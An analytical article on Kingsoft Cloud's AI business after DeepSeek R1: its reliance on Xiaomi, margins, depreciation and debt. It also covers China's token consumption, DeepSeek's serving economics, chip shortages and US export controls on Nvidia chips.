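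In 2025 the ecosystem's dealings with Kingsoft Cloud also reached 94% of the annual cap that shareholders had set, Zou said in March 2026. Kingsoft Cloud's revenue from the ecosystem over the four quarters adds up to about 2.6 billion yuan, which implies a cap of roughly 2.8 billion for 2025 and leaves about 8.5 billion for 2026 and 2027 combined. If Xiaomi and Kingsoft used all of that, they would spend over a billion yuan a quarter on average.

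### Training, inference and sales by the token

R1 had opposite effects on two groups of customers that trained models. Kingsoft Cloud's managers said in May 2025 that DeepSeek's success had somewhat reduced demand from older Chinese model companies. A CLSA analyst had suggested that some of these companies might give up developing their own models now that they could use R1. Most had signed long contracts, which limited the immediate loss. Meanwhile, internet companies and firms in newer industries had seen what DeepSeek achieved with modest resources and wanted to train models themselves. Managers saw no overall harm from R1. They gave no figures, but the most specific new business they linked to DeepSeek was this second group's demand for training rather than hosting.

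Inference became more important later. In StatementDog's *Kingsoft Cloud Holdings Ltd (KC) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, Zou said the company was still holding resources in reserve for a surge in inference while it met demand for training. By March 2026, more than half of potential new demand was for inference. Kingsoft Cloud had delivered an inference cluster to a video streaming company with over 100 million users, the kind of large outside customer that Zou had been unable to find a year earlier. A large financial technology company was also paying for inference by the token.

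The financial company bought a model API service, while the streaming company got a cluster, presumably rented, and may run any model on it, including its own. A rise in inference therefore doesn't necessarily mean a rise in sales of open models, whether DeepSeek's or anyone else's.

In March 2026 Zou called the model API service the fastest-growing business in the company's history, and another manager said it had better profit margins. Zou said Kingsoft Cloud hosts nearly all the open models, but he described Xiaomi's MiMo as the key to the company's inference strategy and counted the work for MiMo as part of the service. So some of this growth also depended on Xiaomi. Kingsoft Cloud credited both AI infrastructure and model API services for the growth in the second quarter of 2026.

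In November 2026 Kingsoft Corporation, the company's largest shareholder, used calmer language, saying the scale of the model API business had remained "steady" (稳健, which can also mean "sound"). Its statement, published as sponsored content in 财新网's *金山软件公布2026年第三季度业绩* (2026), also reported 115% growth in AI billings and mentioned training and heavy inference work for key customers. Kingsoft Corporation would be unlikely to call the API business steady if it had caused much of that growth, so clusters for large customers probably contributed more.

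Kingsoft Cloud was still improving the model API service. It had added a router that picks a model for each request and an interface for batch jobs, which don't need an immediate answer. It had also raised the throughput of several main models by up to 140%, according to 格隆汇's *三季度AI云账单收入同比大增115% 金山云助力AI应用加速规模化落地* (2026). Higher throughput lowers the cost of each token, but it raises income only if customers buy more tokens or the price doesn't fall. On the November call, Zou said a range of open models was thriving and demand for inference was growing fast, according to ITBear科技资讯's *金山云 Kingsoft Cloud Holdings Limited 2026 年第三季度业绩电话会文字稿* (2026).

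In its results for the last quarters of 2024 and 2025, Kingsoft Cloud did not disclose how much money came from DeepSeek's models. It also did not divide AI billings between training and inference, or between rented servers and model API sales. When a Goldman Sachs analyst asked for the split between training and inference in March 2026, managers gave the share of potential demand but not of actual billings. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate what the company earned from hosting DeepSeek. The pattern of customers and revenue makes a large contribution unlikely in 2025, though this is less certain for 2026.

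### Prices and the cost of the machines

On the March 2025 call, the CLSA analyst said that prices for high-performance AI services had fallen during 2024 and that inference capacity was fairly plentiful, and asked how this competition would affect earnings. Henry He replied that AI services had higher margins than ordinary cloud computing and that the balance of supply and demand favoured Kingsoft Cloud. He declined to explain the pricing further, calling it a business secret.

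Two months later Zou was less confident. He said AI customers were becoming fewer and larger, which was affecting the terms of new projects but not those of earlier long-term contracts. Kingsoft Cloud was also using partners' servers for its smaller customers and sharing the profit with those partners, which saved cash but reduced its gross margin.

Prices then rose. In March 2026 Kingsoft Cloud's managers said they would charge new customers significantly more, partly to pass on higher equipment costs and partly because demand was strong enough. They tended not to raise prices under existing contracts when the company already had the equipment. 凤凰网 reported that by the third quarter the company was repricing existing AI contracts too, and that it named this as the main reason its gross margin had improved from the previous quarter.

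Even so, the gross margin was just 15.5%, almost the same as a year earlier and down from 19.1% in the last quarter of 2024. Over those seven quarters, AI billings rose from 34% to 61% of public cloud revenue. If AI computing earned the higher margins that Henry He described, this shift should have raised the company's overall margin.

Depreciation explains much of the gap. Kingsoft Cloud spreads the price of each server it buys over the years it expects to use the machine, and counts part of that price as a cost each quarter. Depreciation and amortisation within the cost of sales rose from 343 million yuan in the fourth quarter of 2024 to 1,230 million in the third quarter of 2026, or from 15% of revenue to 35%. Managers often pointed to adjusted EBITDA, which excludes depreciation, interest and tax. Because it leaves out the cost of the chips, it makes a company that rents them out look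 more profitable than it is. The adjusted EBITDA margin rose from 16.1% to 28.4% during 2025.

The accounts may overstate the cost of the servers. Henry He said in March 2025 that Kingsoft Cloud wrote off its servers over four years, while Amazon, Google and Microsoft used five. If the four-year policy still applied and covered all the depreciation in the third quarter of 2026, a five-year schedule would have lowered that quarter's cost by about 246 million yuan, enough to turn the net loss into a profit. The longer schedule would be justified only if customers still paid good rent for the chips in their fifth year.

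Operating profit did improve. Managers celebrated adjusted operating profits of 15 million yuan in the third quarter of 2025 and 55 million in the fourth. The adjustment mainly excludes the cost of shares given to staff. Without gains from selling property and equipment, the company made losses of 6 million and 18 million, as Kingsoft Cloud disclosed in the same release. It made its first operating profit under standard accounting rules in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, the profit was 47.9 million yuan, compared with a loss of 145 million a year before. About four fifths of that improvement came from higher sales at nearly the same gross margin, and the rest from lower overheads.

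### Interest, cash and debt

Interest turned the operating profit into a loss. Kingsoft Cloud paid 205 million yuan of interest in the third quarter of 2026, more than three times what it paid in the last quarter of 2024. It lost 118 million yuan after tax, compared with 8 million a year earlier. A one-off subsidy had helped the earlier result, so the comparison overstates the deterioration. Kingsoft Cloud reported a loss of 437 million yuan for the first half of 2026, down from 773 million in the first half of 2025.

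Li Yi, who had replaced Henry He as finance chief, emphasised cash. Kingsoft Cloud spent 6.2 billion yuan in cash on equipment and other assets in the third quarter of 2026, and operating cash flow covered almost all of it. For a fast-growing company, this is substantial evidence against the criticism that it depends on loans.

But operating cash flow of 6.2 billion yuan is far more than the quarter's revenue of 3.5 billion, which means much of the cash can't have come from services delivered in that quarter. The most likely source is customers' advance payments. Li had said in March that these should cover about half of capital spending in 2026. A prepayment counts as operating cash flow when it arrives, but it also creates a liability because the company still owes the customer computing. Prepayments are safer than a bank loan as long as Kingsoft Cloud can deliver, but some of its future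 revenue will bring in no new cash.

| Million yuan | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | End of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property and equipment | 4,630 | 10,095 | 20,701 |
| Short-term and long-term borrowings | 3,886 | 6,372 | 8,791 |
| Owed to related parties | 1,894 | 2,934 | 5,413 |
| Other non-current liabilities | 790 | 2,646 | 7,436 |
| Total liabilities | 12,087 | 17,416 | 31,661 |
| Shareholders' equity | 5,505 | 9,313 | 8,786 |

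凤凰网 emphasised the rise in total liabilities, which grew by about 14.2 billion yuan in nine months, from 65% to 78% of assets. Borrowings account for only 17% of the rise. Of the items in the table, other non-current liabilities rose the most, but the company's announcement did not break them down. They may include leases and prepayments for long contracts.

The announcement did not name the related parties either, or explain the debts to them, which have almost tripled since the end of 2024. On a call in March 2025, Henry He said that Kingsoft Cloud was arranging leases and other finance directly with its shareholders, and on a call in May he named Xiaomi as a leasing partner. If these arrangements make up much of the debt, Xiaomi is helping to pay for machines that it then rents. Xiaomi also owns shares in Kingsoft Cloud and supplies the model at the centre of the company's inference strategy.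 This support makes Kingsoft Cloud less likely to run short of money suddenly. But if Xiaomi cut its AI spending, Kingsoft Cloud could lose a major customer and a source of finance at the same time, and would still have to pay for the machines.

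## How rising AI use met China's limited supply of chips

Kingsoft Cloud bought its machines expecting cheaper models to increase demand for computing. As in the Jevons paradox, spending rises only if use grows by a larger factor than the price falls. Suppose a company buys 100 million tokens a month at $10 per million, for $1,000, and the price then drops to $1 per million. Its monthly bill would fall to $500 if it then bought 500 million tokens, but rise to $2,000 if it bought 2 billion.

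The number of chips follows the same rule if the price fell because each chip now produces more tokens. But a price can also fall because the seller accepts less profit, as Baidu did when it offered DeepSeek's models for free for two weeks. The seller then needs more chips to produce the extra tokens, and may earn less.

Reasoning models increase token use even when the number of questions stays the same, because they write so much before answering. Li Boxun, chief technology officer of the computing company Infinigence AI, put a typical exchange with a reasoning model at about 10,000 tokens, rising to more than 50,000 in 2026, according to The Business Times' *The AI token takeover in China* (2026). The price per token would have to fall by four fifths to keep the cost of an exchange the same. Agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps, use far more. A simple question takes about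 1,000 tokens, while a day of continuous work by a coding agent takes about 7 million, according to 观察者网's *激增1400倍的Token背后，中国大模型正在悄悄改变什么？* (2026).

Prices also fell. 观察者网 puts the input price of a representative model at $30 per million tokens in spring 2023 and $0.07 in mid-2026, a fall by a factor of about 430. By the broadest estimate, China's daily token use grew about 5,000-fold between early 2024 and June 2026. Dividing the growth in use by the fall in price suggests that spending grew roughly twelvefold, but this is probably too low because the periods don't match and $30 was the price of an expensive model. Sellers' own figures are better evidence that spending rose, though both sellers cited here started from a small base. Alibaba Cloud said its token revenue had grown more than 15 times since the start of 2026, and Zhipu said its API revenue in the first quarter was sixty times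 that of a year earlier, The Business Times reported.

### One day of DeepSeek's service

In March 2025 DeepSeek published figures from its own service that show how many chips it used to handle a given volume of tokens. They cover the 24 hours from noon on 27 February. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, which reproduces DeepSeek's text, says that V3 and R1 together processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. For 342 billion of the input tokens, the system could reuse stored results from earlier requests. The service used 226.75 servers on average and 278 at its peak, each with eight H800 chips.

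DeepSeek used 1,814 chips on average, each handling about 428 million tokens a day, including 93 million output tokens. At DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, running them for the day cost $87,072, or about 52 cents per million output tokens if the whole cost is assigned to output.

Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) gives the prices behind DeepSeek's theoretical revenue of $562,027:

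| Tokens | Billions in the day | R1 price per million | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, stored results reused | 342 | $0.14 | $47,880 |
| Input, newly processed | 266 | $0.55 | $146,300 |
| Output | 168 | $2.19 | $367,920 |
| Total | 776 | – | $562,100 |

The small difference from DeepSeek's total comes from rounding. DeepSeek described the result as a profit of 545% on cost, but it did not actually earn this much, because V3 was cheaper than R1, the website and app were free, and DeepSeek gave discounts at night. The cost includes only the rent of the chips that served users, not research, training or staff.

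The day's figures also show that DeepSeek ran one of the world's most popular AI services on few machines by industry standards, which puts investors' hopes for Kingsoft Cloud in proportion. A cloud company that had rented DeepSeek all 1,814 chips at $2 an hour would have earned about $8 million a quarter, roughly 11% of Kingsoft Cloud's AI billings in early 2025.

A smaller host gets less out of each chip. To generate a token, the chips read the weights they need from memory. With one conversation in progress, they read about 37 GB for each token. With a thousand, they read nearly all of the model's 671 GB at each step, but each step produces a thousand tokens, so they read less than 0.7 GB per token. The saving is small with only two or ten users at a time, because different conversations use different experts. The German company Aleph Alpha notes in *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model*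 (2025) that a host of a mixture-of-experts model needs many more users than a host of a dense model to reach the same economy of scale.

DeepSeek also moved servers to research and training at night, when fewer people were using the service. If it had kept all 278 serving users all day, the day's cost would have been $106,752, 23% higher. A host that does no research of its own has to find other work for its chips at night, and the batch jobs that Kingsoft Cloud later began to sell can provide some.

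Good software narrows the gap between demand and the supply of chips. The LMSYS team calculated a cost of $0.20 per million output tokens for its 12 servers. That corresponds to about $2 per chip per hour on servers that generate replies at full speed all day. The figure excludes the servers that process prompts, so it isn't comparable with DeepSeek's 52 cents. A busy host could aim for this cost, but it isn't typical.

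The type of chip also matters. At 50 tokens per second for each user, R1 produced 982 tokens per second per chip on Nvidia's H200 and 74 on the H100, according to SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* and *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*. The two chips calculate equally fast, but the H200 has 141 GB of memory and the H100 has 80 GB. Memory probably doesn't explain the whole thirteenfold difference, because SemiAnalysis tested the H200 over five months with more kinds of software and the H100 for less than a week.

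### What the national token figures count

China's National Data Administration estimates how many tokens AI models process in the country each day. Its head, Liu Liehong, gave figures of 100 billion for the start of 2024 and more than 30 trillion for the end of June 2025, according to TechNode's *China reports surge in token consumption as AI applications expand* (2025). Later figures, published by the Fujian provincial government (2026), rise from just over 1 trillion at the start of 2025 to 100 trillion at the end of that year and 140 trillion in March 2026. CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026) gives a total of 21.1 quadrillion for 2025, an average of 58 trillion a day.

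The latest estimates of China's daily AI token use are for June 2026. Most outlets, including TechNode in *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026), give more than 500 trillion. 观察者网 separates this broad estimate from an officially monitored core of 175 trillion. If the core figure continues the earlier series, use grew by 25% from March's 140 trillion. Comparing March's figure with the broad estimate gives growth of more than 250%, but most of that may come from the wider definition.

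| Date | Tokens per day | H800 chips needed at DeepSeek's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 1 trillion | 2,300 |
| End of June 2025 | 30 trillion | 70,000 |
| End of 2025 | 100 trillion | 234,000 |
| March 2026 | 140 trillion | 327,000 |
| June 2026, monitored core | 175 trillion | 409,000 |
| June 2026, broad estimate | 500 trillion | 1,170,000 |

The last column assumes that every model needs as much computing power to run as V3 or R1 did in February 2025, and that the national figures count input and output as DeepSeek did. Smaller models and better software would lower the numbers, while less busy hosts would raise them. The numbers are useful only for the order of magnitude, which rose from a few thousand good chips to serve China's users at the start of 2025 to several hundred thousand by mid-2026.

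The figures measure the amount of processing rather than users, customers or revenue, and they include closed models. According to CGTN (2026), ByteDance's Doubao, whose weights are not public, used more than 120 trillion tokens a day in March 2026. The national figure was then 140 trillion, which leaves at most 20 trillion for Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and everyone else, an implausibly small amount. The Business Times reported that Doubao had passed 180 trillion by June, more than the total for the whole monitored core. The official count must leave out part of ByteDance's traffic or measure it differently.

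Even by the broad estimate, Doubao made up more than a third of the total. Kingsoft Cloud can't host Doubao, and ByteDance has its own cloud company. So a large part of the growth that investors hoped for in February 2025 came from a closed model that independent hosts can't host.

### Idle data centres and scarce chips

In March 2025, Caiwei Chen of MIT Technology Review reported Chinese media estimates that up to 80% of China's newly built computing capacity was unused (*China built hundreds of AI data centers to catch the AI boom. Now many stand unused*, 2025). Local governments and investors with little experience of the business had rushed to build data centres after ChatGPT's success. The monthly rent for a server with eight H100 chips had fallen from a peak of about 180,000 yuan to 75,000.

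A data centre can be empty while customers nearby can't get the chips they want. Developers had put many of the new sites in remote regions with cheap electricity, which suit training a model over several weeks better than answering users in distant cities quickly. The type of chip also matters. A server with eight of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips has 512 GB of memory (64 GB per chip), which is too little for R1. A centre with a few hundred poorly connected chips from several makers adds to the national chip total but can't run a large model efficiently.

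By June 2026 the glut had shrunk. China's AI computing capacity had reached 2,185 exaflops (one exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second), up 177% in a year, and its computing facilities were 71.4% in use, according to industry ministry data in Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026). While capacity grew 2.8-fold, token use grew almost sixfold by the monitored core and almost seventeenfold by the broad estimate. Better software can absorb some of that difference, but it is unclear whether it can absorb all of it.

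Shijie Wang's *The PRC's Token Economy Takes Shape* (2026) cites Chinese brokers' reports of a "compute shortage" and rising cloud prices. Large internet companies were signing long-term contracts to secure capacity, according to a state television report carried in 华尔街见闻's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿*. The shortage was partly global. The Business Times reported that data-centre construction had tightened the supply of memory chips and processors since August 2025, and that some memory prices had more than doubled.

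Officials were still trying to fix the mismatch between computing supply and demand at the end of 2026. More than 80% of AI computing capacity was in eight national hubs, according to 每经网's *国家数据局：鼓励基于词元应用的商业模式创新* (2026). Guangdong and the city of Hefei had set up platforms to match spare capacity with demand elsewhere, according to Xinhua's *생산·유통·응용까지...작은 토큰으로 여는 거대한 AI 생태계* (2026). In November Liu Liehong promised to prevent low-quality duplicate construction, 每经网 reported. His promise suggests that some new data centres were not full.

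### From the H20 to the remote-access rule

R1 arrived when the best chip that Nvidia could legally sell in China was the H20. Nvidia had designed it to stay under the October 2023 US limits, which mainly restricted calculating speed. The H20 calculates at about 15% of the H800's speed, so it is poor for training. But it has 96 GB of memory and reads from it about a fifth faster than the H800 does. Since reading weights from memory often limits how fast a model can generate text, the H20 was much better at running R1 than one would expect from its calculating speed, and one server with eight of them could hold the whole model. In February 2025, Reuters reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had sharply increased their H20 orders because of DeepSeek.

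In April Washington closed this gap by requiring Nvidia to get a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth. Nvidia disclosed the requirement on 15 April and said it expected charges of up to $5.5 billion. By then Kingsoft Cloud had done much of its buying.

The policy then changed several times:

- In July 2025 Nvidia said US officials had assured it of licences, and in August it agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.
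- Beijing now objected. The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia on 31 July over alleged security flaws in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and officials discouraged companies from buying it.
- In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US government. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs officials were at first turning the chips away, and later that Beijing had cleared purchases by several large companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba.

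Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips located in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unlike the earlier restrictions, it covers who uses a chip as well as where the chip goes.

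Kingsoft Cloud says in its 2025 annual report that it is based in China and operates mainly there. A rule on data centres abroad should therefore affect it less directly than a ban on imports. The rule could even help Kingsoft Cloud if Chinese companies that lose access to machines abroad look for them at home and pay more for those it already has. The danger is that, without new chips, Kingsoft Cloud might be unable to provide what customers have paid for in advance.

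On the earnings call five days after the rule took effect, Zou Tao said that technology, supply and demand, and regulation were interacting in more complex ways than before, according to ITBear科技资讯's transcript. He said the effects were short-term fluctuations that did not change the industry's long-term potential.

### Huawei's chips as a substitute

Huawei's Ascend chips ran DeepSeek's models in February 2025, both on Huawei's own cloud and at the installation in Dongguan. By December 2026, DeepSeek said the newer Ascend 950 was handling substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Running a finished model is easier for a new chip than training one, because engineers can adapt the software to one model at a time and a faulty server interrupts some conversations, whereas in training it can halt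 work on thousands of chips.

Making enough chips is a harder problem. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China, and Colossus 2 is the largest in the world. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy than Nvidia's to do the same work. China has plenty of electricity, so the extra energy use matters less than the shortage of chips.

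A comparison of two sites can't measure the gap between two countries, especially when much of China's capacity is spread over smaller centres. Chinese researchers are working on ways to use that capacity. At a conference in November, Zheng Weimin of Tsinghua University described methods for linking chips in different places, combining different types of chips and separating stages of the work, according to *从1000亿到500万亿* (李, 2026). These methods could put some idle chips to use, though long distances and mixed hardware tend to reduce each chip's output.

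### Open models and the export controls

Many people took DeepSeek's success as proof that the US export controls had failed. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the first round of controls, for about $5.6 million in chip rental, not counting earlier research. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025. He had a commercial interest in ending them, but later usage figures partly support his view. 观察者网 reported that Chinese models' share of tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace used mostly by independent developers around the world, rose from 6% in early 2025 to 61.5% in July 2026.

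Because the weights of Chinese open models are public, American cloud companies can run them on Nvidia's newest chips, as Amazon and Microsoft did with R1. Restrictions on chips in China therefore do little to stop people elsewhere from using Chinese models, but they do affect who gets paid. When a foreign company hosts an open model, the Chinese company that made it may receive none of the revenue. In September 2026, Chinese models handled 65% of OpenRouter's tokens but received 30% of developers' spending, so each token brought in, on average, less than a quarter as much as one from other models.

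Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, made the opposing argument in *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). He expected Chinese companies to match the best American models for a time, but argued that the larger American stock of chips would still determine how widely each country could use AI. A company can train a good model with a few thousand chips, but may need hundreds of thousands to serve everyone who wants it. This view fits DeepSeek's breakdowns in January 2025, the rush for the H20, the shortage of 2026 and Washington's decision to restrict memory bandwidth, which matters most for running models.

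But the shortage is weaker evidence of the controls' effect than it looks, because memory was scarce everywhere and Beijing rejected chips that Washington would have allowed. The controls also affect model development. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot's open models rank among China's best, so efficiency gains have not removed even a leading developer's need for chips. V3 showed that Chinese companies could build a strong model despite the controls, but the evidence since then suggests that the controls slow the development of new models and make them more expensive to serve in China.
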